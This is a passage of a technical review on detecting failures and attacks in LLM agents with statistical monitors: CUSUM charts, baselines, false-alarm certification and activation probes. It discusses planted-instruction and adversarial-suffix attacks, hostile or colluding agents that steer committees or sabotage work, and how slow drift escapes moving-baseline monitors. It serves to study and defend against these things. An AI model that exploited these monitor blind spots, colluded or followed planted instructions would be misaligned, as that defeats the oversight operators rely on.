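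The larger risk is that the new runs differ from the old ones. Sunny Dubey measured this in *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures*, using 2,823 agent episodes from 25 datasets. The agents ran on three small open models and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. Dubey gives the number of episodes with real tools as 770 in one place and as all 2,823 in another. The monitor reads telemetry, not activations. It converts each step into a vector of at least 43 numbers that describe the text, the model's uncertainty about its tokens, and the action, such as which tool the agent called and whether it returned an error.

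A small recurrent network predicts each step's vector from the steps before it. Its internal connections are random and fixed, and Dubey fits only the final layer, on healthy episodes, which takes 1.7 seconds. The squared prediction errors for text, uncertainty and actions, standardised against healthy data, go into three separate CUSUMs. The monitor uses the highest of the three, so that a change in the four uncertainty numbers does not get lost among the rest. Dubey sets the threshold from the highest value in each held-out healthy episode.

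To test detection, Dubey injected failures into live runs and set the threshold for false alarms in 5% of the healthy validation episodes. Detection varied widely across nine datasets:

| Injected failure | Share detected |
|---|---|
| Agent repeats itself in a loop | 48% to 100% |
| Tool errors that set off further errors | 17% to 100%, and at least 55% on seven datasets |
| Abrupt change of goal | 66% to 86% on four of the five datasets that include it |
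| Malformed tool results | 5% to 50% |
| Wrong document returned by a search | 0% to 20% |

The monitor is much better at detecting changes in what an agent does than errors in the content the agent handles. Adding nine measurements of content, such as whether a search result resembles the query, raised detection of corrupted content from 28% to 59%. Goal changes were detectable only when they were abrupt. No monitor based on step-by-step prediction errors detected slow ones, as one would expect if the forecast adapts along with the agent.

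Dubey then moved a monitor from Qwen2.5 7B to Llama 3.1 8B, keeping the tasks, tools and injected failures the same. Its AUC was 0.527, barely better than guessing, and it raised false alarms in 75% of healthy episodes. Recalibrating it on healthy Llama episodes raised the AUC to 0.885, so the failures were detectable and the problem was the old baseline. Moving an activation monitor between models would be at least as hard, because the same position in two models' activation vectors has no common meaning.

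Even changing a setting on the same model can invalidate the baseline. Dubey ran 30 episodes with no injected failures at a higher sampling temperature, which makes the model's choice of tokens more random, and 11 of them failed. With the old calibration, the monitor caught one of the three failures in which the agent made up a figure, and it did no better than chance at ranking failed episodes above healthy ones. With a baseline rebuilt at the higher temperature, it still gave false alarms in 36% of healthy episodes, perhaps because the new baseline came from so few runs. Dubey concludes that the healthy data must match the deployment in temperature, tools and timing.

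With a suitable baseline, accumulating evidence across steps helped most when failures had time to develop. The CUSUM monitor detected more failures than a memoryless detector that uses each step's Mahalanobis distance, which is its distance from the healthy average, adjusted for how features normally vary, separately and together. Across 1,002 episodes with injected failures, the monitor's detection rate was 9 percentage points higher when at most three steps followed the onset, 14 points higher with four to eight, and 40 points higher with nine or more. On an outside collection of 1,882 agent runs, the monitor ranked failures fairly well (an AUROC of 0.745) but detected only 4.8% of them at the 5% limit. 61% of those failures ended within three steps of their onset.

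Some checks need no statistical baseline. Dubey wrote software that recomputes an agent's stated total from the tool results it received and confirms that it made every required call. On the same episodes, these checks caught 96% of failures with no false alarms in 63 healthy runs, while the monitor caught 54% with 11 false alarms. They also worked unchanged on Llama, catching all 110 failures with no false alarms in 10 healthy runs. When the software rolled a failing run back to its last fact-gathering step and told the agent which check had failed, the agent recovered in 45% of cases, compared with 16% when it simply tried again. Such checks are possible only where the correct result can be computed, so they cannot replace a monitor on open-ended tasks.

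### Baselines from the opening of the same run

A baseline estimated from the current run automatically matches the model, its settings and the task, and it removes differences between runs. In the earlier example, where differences between runs account for a tenth of the variance in healthy scores, nine independent tokens from the current run estimate its normal average as well as a perfect average over all past runs does. If the scores were as strongly correlated as Itkin's, this would take about 200 tokens, and reducing the error to 0.05 would take several thousand.

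*Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes* (Alshaalan and Rodrigues, 2026) takes its baseline from the system prompt, the developer's fixed instructions that come before the user's message. The method is designed to detect adversarial suffixes, strings that an attacker's software has optimised to make a model comply with a harmful request. It tracks the entropy of the model's next-token prediction as the model reads each token, so it needs the output probabilities but not the activations.

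If H is the entropy at a token of the user's message, the standardised score is

Z = (H − median)/(1.48 × MAD).

The median here is the median of the system prompt's entropies. The MAD (median absolute deviation) is the median distance of those entropies from that median. The factor of 1.48 makes the MAD match the standard deviation for normal data. A few extreme tokens barely affect the median or the MAD, but could badly distort an ordinary average and standard deviation. CUSUM then adds up the Z values without subtracting anything else.

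The test used 1,012 attacks from five methods and 1,012 benign messages that were equally improbable overall, so that a simple measure of improbability could not separate them. On Llama 2 7B, the detector had an AUROC of 0.88, compared with 0.77 for the best rule based on the average improbability in a short window. Its F1 score, which combines the share of attacks caught with the share of alarms that are correct, was 0.82, compared with 0.74 for the rule. The detector had the higher F1 score on all six models, though the difference was negligible on one. Of the messages that triggered the detector, 80% were attacks that set it off only inside the suffix, and 20% were benign.

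Much of the gain came from accumulating evidence across tokens. With entropy, CUSUM had an F1 score of 0.82, compared with 0.70 for a single-token threshold. With the improbability of each token, the scores were 0.87 and 0.73. A suffix can affect many tokens in a row, which suits CUSUM better than the short hallucinated spans in RAGTruth.

However, the threshold came from labelled attacks and benign messages, and it did not transfer well to new types of attack. When Alshaalan and Rodrigues set the threshold without one type of attack and then tested on that type, CUSUM's average F1 score was 0.45 to 0.49, slightly below that of the best window rule. The system prompt also seems to be an imperfect baseline. Subtracting an extra 0.5 per token, which should protect against false alarms, lowered the F1 score on every model, while adding 0.5 raised it. This may be because ordinary user messages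 have lower entropy than the system prompt, which made the baseline too high for them. It may also be because attack messages are longer, and a sum that climbs at every token ends up higher on longer messages.

The system prompt would be a poor baseline for an agent's normal behaviour, because the model reads it but does not write it, and because instructions differ from code and tool output. The first few thousand tokens the agent writes would be a better baseline, but they may be mostly planning, while the rest of the run is debugging. The monitor also cannot detect changes while it collects these tokens, and if the agent reads planted instructions in its first file, the monitor will treat the compromised behaviour as normal.

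*Self-starting* charts, which Gandy and Kvaløy list among the older remedies, shorten the blind period. They compare each score with the average of all earlier ones, then include it in that average. This works if the run stays healthy for long enough. Suppose the mean shifts by one standard deviation after n healthy tokens. After another n tokens, the shifted scores have moved the average halfway to the new level, so CUSUM stops rising. Without noise, the sum can gain only about 0.19n. For a threshold of 12.4, the run needs at least 65 healthy independent tokens before the change, or the shift may never trigger an alarm.

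### Baselines that keep updating

A moving baseline uses only recent data, so it can follow healthy changes throughout the run. *Control Charts for Multi-Agent Systems* (Helm, Priebe and Duderstadt, 2026) tests one on five simulated agents that ask each other questions and remember the answers. Some of the correct answers change over time, so healthy agents have to keep learning. The researchers compared the agents' answers at different times and reduced the group's state to one number per round. They calculated this number from the text of the answers, so the method needs no access to activations.

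A chart whose limits were calculated once, from rounds 100 to 300, soon raised repeated false alarms as the agents learned. A chart that recalculated its limits from the previous 200 rounds mostly avoided them. Helm and colleagues then made one agent turn hostile at round 400, and it began to give a planted answer, eventually 75% of the time. The chart with moving limits clearly detected this change when it took 10 rounds. When the change took 800 rounds, the limits moved along with the group and the chart raised few alarms, although the slow attack lowered the other agents' long-term accuracy. In 100 repetitions with a simple program in place of the language model, the strictest chart barely distinguished the slow attack from no attack.

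They also prove that such a chart can detect a lasting shift only until the shift fills the window. After that, the chart compares shifted data with shifted data, and the chance of an alarm is the same as before the change. CUSUM has the same weakness if its baseline comes from a moving window. With a window of 200 tokens and a shift of one standard deviation, the increment starts at 0.5 and falls to zero after 100 tokens. By then the sum has gained 25, having passed a threshold of 12.4 after about 29 tokens. But if the score rises by less than 0.005 per token, the baseline follows it so closely that the sum does not build up at all, as with the adapting forecast described earlier.

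A shorter window follows healthy changes more closely but absorbs harmful ones sooner, and its average is noisier. Helm and colleagues conjecture that no monitor can both tolerate all legitimate learning and detect every adversary. Their proof covers only moving baselines and assumes that healthy observations are independent and stationary, an assumption their simulation contradicts. They expect the same trade-off for monitors that read activations but leave the question open. In the simulation, a learning agent and a hostile one could move the monitored number in the same way. If a probe responded to hostility but not to learning, a fixed baseline might be enough.

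### Detecting a change without knowing either distribution

Some methods treat the healthy distribution as unknown from the start, so they don't need a separate baseline. The *generalised likelihood ratio*, introduced earlier for failures of unknown size, can also estimate the healthy mean. For every possible change point, it fits one mean to the scores before it and another to the scores after it. For normal scores with a standard deviation of 1, the evidence for a change with n tokens before it and k after it is

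nk/(n + k) × (mean after − mean before)²/2.

The monitor raises an alarm when the largest of these values over all possible change points reaches a threshold. If the healthy mean were known, the first factor would be k, so the formula shows how much the missing baseline lengthens the delay. For a shift of one standard deviation and a threshold of 14.2 nats, the delay is about 28 tokens with a known baseline. Without one, it is 29 tokens if the change follows 1,000 healthy tokens, 40 if it follows 100, and 66 if it follows 50. If the change follows 28 or fewer healthy tokens, the evidence never reaches the threshold. Not knowing the healthy mean is therefore a minor problem later in a long run. The larger problem is that this method reacts to any lasting change in the mean, including the switch from planning to debugging.

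*Robust detection* instead assumes that the developer can give a range for the average healthy score and the average failing score, such as at most 0.1 for healthy and at least 1 for failing. The two means in these ranges that are hardest to tell apart are 0.1 and 1, called the *least favourable pair*. CUSUM for this pair adds 0.9(x − 0.55) at each token. Its false-alarm guarantee holds for every healthy mean up to 0.1, because lower scores reduce the sum. The KL divergence drops from 0.5 to 0.405 nats, so the delay at a threshold of 14.2 nats grows from 28 tokens to 35.

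This protects against the errors in the first table with little added delay, but the delay grows as the ranges approach each other. If healthy scores could average 0.8 during debugging, the divergence would be 0.02 nats and the delay about 710 tokens. The developer can also allow for a small share of arbitrary outliers. The least favourable pair then limits how much evidence one token can add, so a single odd token cannot trigger an alarm by itself, but the monitor will also miss a real failure that lasts for one token.

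*Kernel* methods assume no particular shape for the distributions and can compare whole activations. A kernel is a measure of similarity that is 1 for identical vectors and falls towards 0 as they move apart. The monitor calculates

average similarity among recent activations + average similarity among reference activations − 2 × average similarity between the two groups.

For suitable kernels and unlimited data, the result is zero only if both groups have the same distribution. *Nearest-neighbour* methods pool the two groups and find the activation closest to each one. With 100 activations in each group and no change, about half of these neighbours should come from the other group. If only 30% do, the groups probably differ. Alshaalan and Rodrigues mention kernel methods among the alternatives to CUSUM that don't require a known likelihood ratio.

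Both approaches can signal a change when activations are only correlated. Activations from neighbouring tokens are similar because the tokens belong to the same passage, so recent activations tend to be each other's nearest neighbours even in a healthy run. The developer could compare tokens that are far apart or calibrate on complete healthy runs, but calibration would again require earlier data. Both approaches also detect a change of subject as readily as a change of intent.

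*Bayesian online detection* expresses uncertainty about the healthy distribution as a probability distribution over its parameters. *Bagel* (Yang, Fearnhead and Grose, 2026) starts with one such distribution for the healthy mean or trend and another for the possible change. After each observation, it updates the probability that no change has occurred and the probability of a change at each earlier time, according to how well each predicted the new value. It raises an alarm when the probability of no change is low enough. The predictions are deliberately vague early in a run. With n healthy scores and little prior knowledge, the predicted variance of the next score is 1 + 1/n, so an unusual score at the second token is much weaker evidence of a change than one after 1,000 tokens.

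The number of possible change points grows with the run, so each update takes longer than the last. A common shortcut is to discard the least likely ones, but one of these may later turn out to be correct. Yang and colleagues instead merge neighbouring times that imply similar behaviour after the change. In simulations of a change in mean with 50 candidate times kept, merging gave an average delay of 282 observations, the same as the exact method, while discarding gave 306. Discarding usually found the same most likely time for the change, but the range it gave for other plausible times was badly wrong.

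They applied the method to a week of Microsoft Azure records showing how many tokens language models generated per coding request. The baseline was the first day, a Friday, and the statistical model allowed for a trend and a daily cycle. The method reported changes on Saturday, Sunday and Monday mornings, and each time it adopted the new pattern as its baseline, much as Xie recommends after an alarm. The second change took about 23 hours to detect because it mainly affected the shape of the daily cycle. The records do not mark true changes, but the timing suggests that the method was detecting the difference between weekday and weekend use. Its initial baseline contained no weekend data, so it could not have recognised weekend use as normal, however carefully it handled uncertainty about Friday.

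### Thousands of dimensions

All these problems grow when the monitor reads a whole activation. For a vector of 4,096 numbers, it must estimate 4,096 averages and about 8.4 million variances and covariances, which describe how the numbers vary together. If the baseline has fewer than 4,096 activations, some directions appear to have no variation. A new healthy activation will almost always differ from the average in those directions, which makes its Mahalanobis distance infinite or undefined.

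The error from estimating covariances shrinks slowly as the developer collects more data. If the developer knew the covariances exactly and the activations were normally distributed, the squared Mahalanobis distance of a healthy activation would average 4,096, with a standard deviation of about 90. With covariances estimated from 16,384 independent activations, four times the number of dimensions, the average rises to about 5,460, so ordinary tokens would score 15 standard deviations too high. Reducing this error to one standard deviation takes about 190,000 independent activations, or roughly four million tokens at the correlation Itkin found between neighbouring scores.

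A developer can avoid estimating covariances by assuming the dimensions are independent, but that assumption can also be badly wrong. Itkin found this with only 33 text features and token probabilities, and activations have over a hundred times as many dimensions.

Even perfect covariances would not prevent dilution. Suppose a failure shifts the activation by one standard deviation in a single unknown direction. This adds 1 to a squared distance that already varies by about 90 from token to token. A monitor that averaged the squared distances of many tokens would need about 130,000 independent tokens for the change to stand out by four standard deviations. Measuring the squared distance of the average activation instead would reduce this to about 360. Kernel and nearest-neighbour methods need no covariance matrix, but they also rely on distances between activations, so they face the same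 dilution.

A probe avoids most of this by reducing the activation to one number, w·x. The developer then needs to estimate only one mean and one variance, and a shift of one standard deviation along the probe's direction provides 0.5 nats per token. However, the monitor ignores every change perpendicular to w. If the healthy variation were equal in all directions, a shift of ten standard deviations in a random direction would typically move the probe's score by only about 0.16 standard deviations, because a random direction in 4,096 dimensions is nearly perpendicular to w. A probe for cheating could therefore miss a drastic change in an agent's internal state along some other direction.

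Using several probes covers more kinds of failure, with a modest increase in detection delay. If an operator runs 20 of them and divides the false-alarm allowance equally, each threshold rises by ln 20, or about 3 nats, which adds about six tokens to the delay in this example. For failures that no probe was trained to recognise, the operator could also measure how far activations are from healthy ones along a few dozen combinations of dimensions that account for most of the healthy variation. A few thousand independent activations would be enough to estimate the covariances, but a failure may well lie outside these combinations.

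## What counts as one false alarm, and how much data can certify its rate?

Once a developer has a baseline and a threshold, they can claim a false-alarm rate, such as 5%. What this means depends on the alarm unit, the thing on which one false alarm is counted. Suppose an agent attempts each of 100 tasks ten times, all 1,000 runs are healthy, and the monitor raises an alarm in 50 of them. The false-alarm rate per run is 5%. The rate per task could be as low as 5%, if the alarms cover every attempt at five tasks, or as high as 50%, if they fall on 50 different tasks. If each attempt has an independent 5% chance of an alarm, the expected share of tasks with at least one is

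1 − (1 − 0.05)^10 = 40.1%.

Gao argues that the unit for counting false alarms should be whatever creates work for the operator. If an engineer reviews a task once, no matter how many attempts triggered an alarm, the unit is the task.

The gap between tokens and whole responses is larger still. *Detection Is Not Early Warning* (De Negri, Sartori and colleagues, 2026) describes linear probes trained on the activations of three open models to recognise responses that fall into repetitive loops. The paper allows false alarms in 5% of healthy responses. Within this limit, a baseline monitor that flagged tokens at random could flag only about one token in 10,000.

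### From average run length to false alarms per run

As mentioned earlier, the time to a false alarm is roughly exponential, which lets an operator convert CUSUM's average run length into a chance per run. Pollak and Tartakovsky (2007), in *Asymptotic Exponentiality of the Distribution of First Exit Times*, prove this for independent scores and a high threshold. Healthy data keep returning the sum to zero, so each climb is a fresh attempt with the same small chance of reaching the threshold. For a run of L tokens and an average run length of γ, the chance of a false alarm is therefore about

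1 − e^(−L/γ).

To keep this at 1% over 100,000 tokens, γ must be about 10 million. The approximation also works at much shorter average run lengths. In Pollak and Tartakovsky's simulations it was accurate for CUSUM at about 120, and *Detecting an Intermittent Change of Unknown Duration* (2022) found a close fit for four detection rules at about 200.

Some factories make short production runs that end before most false alarms would occur. For these, *Monitoring the Ratio of two Normal Variables using EWMA Type Control Charts* (2026) uses a truncated average, which counts a run with no alarm as if the alarm came one observation after the end. The probability of a false alarm per run is easier to interpret, because the truncated average barely responds to rare false alarms. If the share of 100,000-token runs with a false alarm doubled from 1% to 2%, the average would fall only from about 99,500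 tokens to 99,000.

In the standard example, where the mean score shifts by one standard deviation, raising the average run length from 10,000 tokens to 10 million increases CUSUM's delay only from 15 tokens to 29. Each further tenfold reduction in false alarms adds fewer than five tokens to the delay.

This favourable trade-off depends on extreme scores being rare. *Change Detection with the Kernel Cumulative Sum Algorithm* (2019) proves that the average run length grows exponentially with the threshold, but the proof requires e^(q × increment) to average at most 1 on healthy data for some positive q. If the increments are heavy-tailed, this average is infinite for every positive q, and a single extreme score can push the sum over even a high threshold.

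In *Generalized Analysis of a Distributed Energy Efficient Algorithm for Change Detection*, Banerjee and Sharma (2009) calculated how heavy tails affect the average run length in sensor networks. When they raised the threshold from 5 to 8, the average run length grew from 930 to 19,020 observations for normal increments, but only from 800 to 1,880 for a heavy-tailed Pareto distribution. Extrapolated to an average run length of 10 million, their Pareto example would need a threshold of more than 500. If the sum rose by 0.5 per token after a change, the delay would be about 1,000 tokens, compared with 29 for normal increments. They also show that exact log-likelihood ratios avoid the problem for Pareto data, because the logarithm compresses extreme values. Adding up raw probe scores doesn't give this protection, but a developer can limit how much any one token adds to the sum.

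When tokens are correlated, a stricter limit on false alarms adds more to the detection delay. If 22 tokens carry as much evidence as one independent token, as in Itkin's hallucination data, each tenfold reduction in false alarms adds about 100 tokens to the delay. Lasting differences between runs also invalidate the exponential formula, because they concentrate the false alarms in a few healthy runs.

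The formula underestimates false alarms in some medical data. *A Method for Detecting Life-Threatening Signals in Serum Potassium Level* (2016) monitored patients after heart attacks. With an average run length of 180 measurements, the formula predicts a false alarm within the first 60 measurements for 28% of patients, but 39% of the survivors had one. With an average run length of about 1,203, it predicts 5%, but the actual figure was 23%. The study concludes that survivors' potassium levels also changed, though less than in patients who died. Healthy agent runs contain changes too, which is another reason to calibrate on whole runs.

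Dependence is less of a problem for a threshold on single tokens. If each healthy token triggers an alarm with probability at most α, the probability of any alarm in L healthy tokens is at most Lα, however the tokens depend on each other. *Statistical process control via p-values* (2026) uses this fact to prove that the average run length is at least 1/(2α) + 1/2, about half of what independence would give. To guarantee a 1% limit over 100,000 tokens this way, α must be at most one in 10 million, a rate too low to measure directly without a huge amount of healthy data.

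### Why 59 healthy runs are the minimum for a 5% limit

Calibrating on whole runs avoids these formulas. Suppose the developer sets the threshold at the highest score in any of n independent healthy runs. This threshold is too low if more than 5% of future healthy runs will exceed it. That can happen only if all n runs stayed below the level that 5% of healthy runs exceed, which has a probability of 0.95^n. To be 95% confident that the threshold is high enough, the developer needs

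0.95^n ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05/ln 0.95 = 58.4.

The minimum for a 5% limit is therefore 59 runs. A 10% limit requires 29 runs, a 1% limit requires 299 and a 0.1% limit requires 2,995. Conformal risk control requires 19 runs for a 5% limit, because its guarantee holds only on average over calibration sets.

Using only the minimum of 59 healthy runs makes the monitor less sensitive. On average, a new healthy run has a 1/60 (1.7%) chance of scoring above the highest of the 59, so the false alarm rate is typically about a third of the allowed 5%, and the monitor misses failures that a lower threshold would catch. With 1,000 healthy runs, the developer could lower the threshold until 38 of them triggered an alarm and still be 95% confident that the false alarm rate is at most 5%.

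More tokens from the same runs do not help. Suppose 5% of healthy runs include a long debugging phase that the probe mistakes for trouble. Ten runs of 148,000 tokens provide about 1.5 million tokens, but there is a 60% chance (0.95^10) that none of the ten includes such a phase. A threshold set from those runs would then be too low, however precisely the developer had measured their scores. *Distribution-Free Prediction Sets for Two-Layer Hierarchical Models* (2018) found something similar in simulations where each group of observations had its own average. Ranges meant to contain an observation from a new group were about equally reliable with 20, 100 or 1,000 observations per group.

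Repeated attempts at one task have the same limitation. If an agent attempts 59 tasks ten times each and the operator counts false alarms per task, the developer has 59 units, not 590. *Distribution-free inference with hierarchical data* (2023) leaves open how best to divide effort between adding groups and taking more measurements in each. To certify a rate per run or per task, though, the developer needs more independent runs or tasks. Extra tokens still help to train the probe and measure correlation.

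### Four tests with thresholds fixed in advance

Gao used this method to set thresholds with 95% confidence on four prediction tasks, and fixed them before the final test. The task in *Models Under Pressure* is to identify whether a request is high-stakes. The task in the LASR dataset is to predict, before Llama 3.2 3B writes a token, whether it will refuse a request. AgentDojo supplies the planted-instruction test mentioned earlier. In ST-WebAgentBench, an agent uses customer-management software through a browser, and the monitor predicts before each action whether the task will fail.

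For each task, Gao compared three monitors: an observable monitor that uses only observable information, a probe on activations, and a joint monitor that combines the two. The observable monitor uses word patterns and, for every task except the first, also uses forecasts by a larger language model. In each pair of percentages below, the first is the false-alarm rate and the second is the share of positive cases detected.

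| Task and monitor | AUC | With a 5% limit | With a 10% limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-stakes requests, observable | 0.940 | 0.3% / 37.8% | 5.0% / 66.6% |
| High-stakes requests, activations | 0.945 | 1.0% / 50.0% | 2.0% / 64.6% |
| High-stakes requests, joint | 0.957 | 0.7% / 64.2% | 2.3% / 74.2% |
| Refusals, observable | 0.899 | 4.7% / 61.3% | 11.8% / 74.1% |
| Refusals, activations | 0.934 | 1.8% / 71.9% | 8.7% / 77.8% |
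| Refusals, joint | 0.935 | 2.4% / 71.9% | 9.1% / 78.2% |
| Planted instructions, observable | 0.786 | 2.7% / 5.3% | 20.0% / 57.9% |
| Planted instructions, activations at last token | 0.803 | 0% / 5.3% | 18.7% / 52.6% |
| Planted instructions, joint | 0.799 | 0% / 2.6% | 20.0% / 57.9% |
| Planted instructions, mean activation | 0.922 | 0% / 0% | 0% / 10.5% |
| Browser tasks, observable | 0.850 | no threshold | no threshold |
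| Browser tasks, activations | 0.874 | no threshold | no threshold |
| Browser tasks, joint | 0.871 | no threshold | no threshold |

On the first two tasks, with a 5% limit, adding activations to the observable monitor raised detection of high-stakes requests by 26 percentage points (95% interval 15 to 43) and of refusals by 11 points (8 to 14). With a 10% limit, the gains were smaller, and the gain for high-stakes requests could be noise. Some of the refusal requests had also appeared in the training data, but excluding them still left a gain of 8 points at the 5% limit. No monitor reached 80% detection at both limits, the standard Gao had set beforehand.

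The planted-instruction test grouped up to ten attempts at the same task into one case. A case counted as a false alarm if any safe attempt triggered the monitor, and as a detection if any unsafe attempt did. Of the 82 cases, 75 had a safe attempt, 38 had an unsafe one, and 31 had both. The mean-activation monitor had an AUC of 0.922 on single attempts, but it detected none of the 38 cases with an unsafe attempt. Its 5% threshold was too high because it was the second-highest score among 100 calibration cases, and each case's score was that of its highest-scoring safe attempt.

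The other three monitors exceeded the 10% limit, raising false alarms in 14 or 15 of the 75 cases with a safe attempt (18.7% to 20.0%). A mismatch between the new and calibration tasks probably contributed, but the choice of unit also mattered. When Gao used one attempt per case and recalibrated, the observable monitor's detection rate at the 10% limit ranged from 5% to 94%, depending on which of the ten attempts was used.

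These results are too limited to establish that activation monitors fail on agents. The test had 38 cases with an unsafe attempt, fewer than the 40 Gao had required. It covered one model, one type of attack and four groups of tasks, and every detection at the 5% limit came from the group that used the messaging program Slack. For the browser tasks, Gao had only 23 independent healthy units for calibration, fewer than the 29 needed for a 10% limit. The monitors therefore never raised an alarm, and Gao does not count the absence of false alarms as a success.

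De Negri and colleagues had better results with their loop detectors. Thresholds meant for a 5% false-alarm rate gave rates of 4.5% to 5.6% on new prompts from the same sources, and less than 1% on sources left out of training and calibration. They had far more calibration data, with ten responses to each of 364 prompts. But the responses were at most 4,096 tokens long and the models used no tools, so the probes faced much less variety than they would in a long agent run.

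Gao also tried training the refusal probe to perform well at low false-alarm rates. This lowered its AUC from 0.934 to 0.918, but at the 10% limit it detected 81.1% of refusals instead of 77.8%, with fewer false alarms. Choosing a probe by AUC can therefore mean choosing the worse alarm. A similar attempt for the 5% limit reduced detection from 71.9% to 57.4%, so the method is not a reliable improvement.

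### When failures are rare

Even an accurate monitor produces mostly false alarms if failures are rare enough. Suppose an operator has 100,000 runs a month, one in 1,000 fails, and the monitor catches 80 of the 100 failures. The table shows how many of its alarms would be real at different false-alarm rates per run.

| False-alarm rate | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real | Healthy runs needed to certify the rate |
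|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4,995 | 1.6% | 59 |
| 1% | 999 | 7.4% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 100 | 44% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 10 | 89% | about 30,000 |

At a 1% false-alarm rate, the operator would have to check about 13 alarms to find one failure. For half the alarms to be real, the rate would have to be 0.08%, and certifying that rate takes about 3,700 independent healthy runs. The table is optimistic because it keeps detection at 80% while the threshold rises.

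Serious failures may be rarer than this. According to SecurityBrief New Zealand, OpenAI monitored tens of millions of runs by its internal coding agents over five months. About 1,000 conversations triggered moderate alerts, many of them because staff were deliberately testing the system, and no real conversation triggered the most serious level. That is at most about one alert per 10,000 runs. A monitor with a 1% false-alarm rate per run would have raised at least 100,000 false alerts.

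### What an alarm should trigger

How many false alarms are acceptable depends on what each one costs. If C is the cost of a false alarm, B is the benefit of catching a failure and q is the probability that the run is failing, an alarm is worthwhile when qB > (1 − q)C, or

q > C/(B + C).

If catching a failure does 1,000 times as much good as a false alarm does harm, the monitor should act once the probability of a failure exceeds 0.1%. If it does only ten times as much good, the threshold rises to 9%.

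Interrupting a healthy agent can be costly because it may ruin work that would have succeeded. Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026), in *The Intervention Paradox*, trained a small language model to predict failure from an agent's steps, without using activations. When it predicted failure, the software either undid the agent's last action or added a warning. If p is the share of tasks that fail without intervention, r the share of those failures that intervention rescues and d the share of successes it ruins, the success rate changes by

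p × r − (1 − p) × d.

Intervention therefore helps only if p is greater than d/(r + d). The predictor had an AUC of 0.94, yet on a question-answering test, even in the best setting for each agent, intervention lowered one agent's success rate from 64% to 38.5% and left another's unchanged. On simulated household tasks, a pilot gave r = 12% and d = 56%, so intervention would help an agent that failed more than 82% of the time. The agent failed 89% of the time, and in the full test intervention raised its success rate from 5.8% to 8.6%. By the same formula, if one run in 1,000 fails and intervention rescues half of those, it must ruin fewer than one in 2,000 successful runs to help.

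A pause does less damage because the work can continue afterwards. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a monitor that reviews an agent's whole run. When something looks wrong, the monitor pauses the run and alerts the user, who can resume it after a false alarm. OpenAI made the first version cautious and then tuned it to interrupt less often.

Each false alarm uses up some of a human reviewer's attention. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers were each asked to approve one clearly dangerous command during a coding session. Only 13.6% refused. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automatic check blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less reason to be careful,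 and Anthropic was evaluating its own product. Still, the decline during sessions suggests that a reviewer who sees mostly false alarms may miss a real one.

An automatic second check can remove many false alarms before they reach a person. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a language model that checks an agent's actions by reading the user's messages and the tool calls, not the activations. A quick first check wrongly flagged 8.5% of harmless actions, and a slower check of the flagged actions reduced that rate to 0.4%. But the second check also raised the share of dangerous actions missed from 6.6% to 17% in a set of 52 real cases.

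At a false-alarm rate of 0.4% per action, about a third of healthy runs with 100 checked actions would have at least one false alarm if errors were independent. Anthropic makes this tolerable by having the agent try another approach after a blocked action. The system involves a person only after three blocks in a row or 20 in total. Under the same assumption, a healthy run would take about 5,000 checked actions on average to reach 20 blocks. Real errors may cluster, since an agent may retry a similar action.

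A probe could be the quick first check. In the monthly example, a probe whose threshold allowed false alarms in 5% of healthy runs and that caught 90 of the 100 failures would send 5,085 runs to the second check. If that check performed as well as Anthropic's, it would pass on about 235 false alarms and 80 real ones, so a quarter of the alarms that reached a person would be real. The developer could certify the probe's 5% limit with 59 healthy runs, but certifying the combined rate of about 0.24% would take nearly 1,300.

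## Do internal states warn earlier than the visible record?

Anthropic's automatic check on agent actions reads messages and tool calls but no activations. A probe is worth adding to such a check only if it catches failures that the check misses, catches them sooner, or costs less. Activations might reveal a change of plan before the text does, because a model has to compute what it will do before it does it. The counterargument is that the model computes its activations from the text, so a good enough monitor of the text already has the same information.

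### What activations can add

Let X be everything a model has read and written up to some token, and let H be its activations. For a model with fixed weights, X determines H, apart from tiny rounding differences. An observer with the full text, the weights and unlimited computing power could therefore recalculate H. The likelihood ratio for text and activations together is the same as for the text alone:

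f₁(X, H)/f₀(X, H) = f₁(X)/f₀(X).

Adding the activations to the visible record leaves the KL divergence unchanged, so Lorden's lower bound on the detection delay stays the same. This holds even though the model samples tokens at random. The model calculates the probabilities for each token from its activations, so a probe can estimate what is coming before the next token appears. But the ideal observer could calculate the same probabilities from the visible record at the same moment.

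Real monitors are far from ideal. Suppose a web page contains instructions in a simple code, and the agent's model decodes them as it reads. A small text classifier can't decode them, but a probe may detect their meaning in the model's activations. A better reader could find the same meaning in the text, but the probe uses the large model's work with little extra computation and without waiting for a second model to read the text. But a linear probe ignores most of each activation, and a language model that reads the text may detect a problem that no probe was trained to find. Only comparing real monitors at the same moment in the same runs can show which is better.

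The argument changes if the monitor cannot see all the text. Let V be the visible part, U the hidden part and F whether the run is failing. U might be a private system prompt, messages between agents, or reasoning that the developer removes from the log. If I stands for the information about F in nats, then

I(F; V, H) = I(F; V) + I(F; H | V), and I(F; H | V) ≤ I(F; U | V).

The last term of the left-hand equation is the evidence the activations add. It is zero when nothing is hidden, and it can never exceed what the hidden text would add. For example, suppose half of a group of agents secretly receive an instruction to sabotage their work and always follow it, but write the same kind of public messages as the others until they act. Until then, the public messages provide no evidence about which agents will sabotage their work, the hidden instruction provides ln 2 ≈ 0.69 nats, and the activations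 provide at most that much. If someone may have altered the model's weights, the weights also count as hidden.

### Probes that read the instruction

Mohsin and Rahman (2026), in *What Do Collusion Probes Read?*, tested a monitor that could not see some of the agents' text. They simulated committees of three to eight agents, all running on Qwen3 14B. The agents discussed a case for four rounds and then voted for either a fair option or a target option. In 1,000 of the episodes, some members received a private instruction to steer the group towards the target without anyone noticing. The monitor saw the public messages and the activations at the end of each message, but not the instruction or the colluders' private channel.

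The table shows the share of these attempts that different monitors caught before the vote, with false alarms in 1% of the other episodes.

| Monitor | What it reads | Attempts caught |
|---|---|---|
| Best language model judge | Public messages | 25% |
| Word-frequency classifier | Public messages | 20% |
| Classifier of members' positions | Each member's public position in every round | 5% |
| Word-frequency classifier | Private prompts and messages | 49% |
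| Probe trained on colluders and honest agents | Activations | 6% |
| Probe trained with refusers as well | Activations | 86% |

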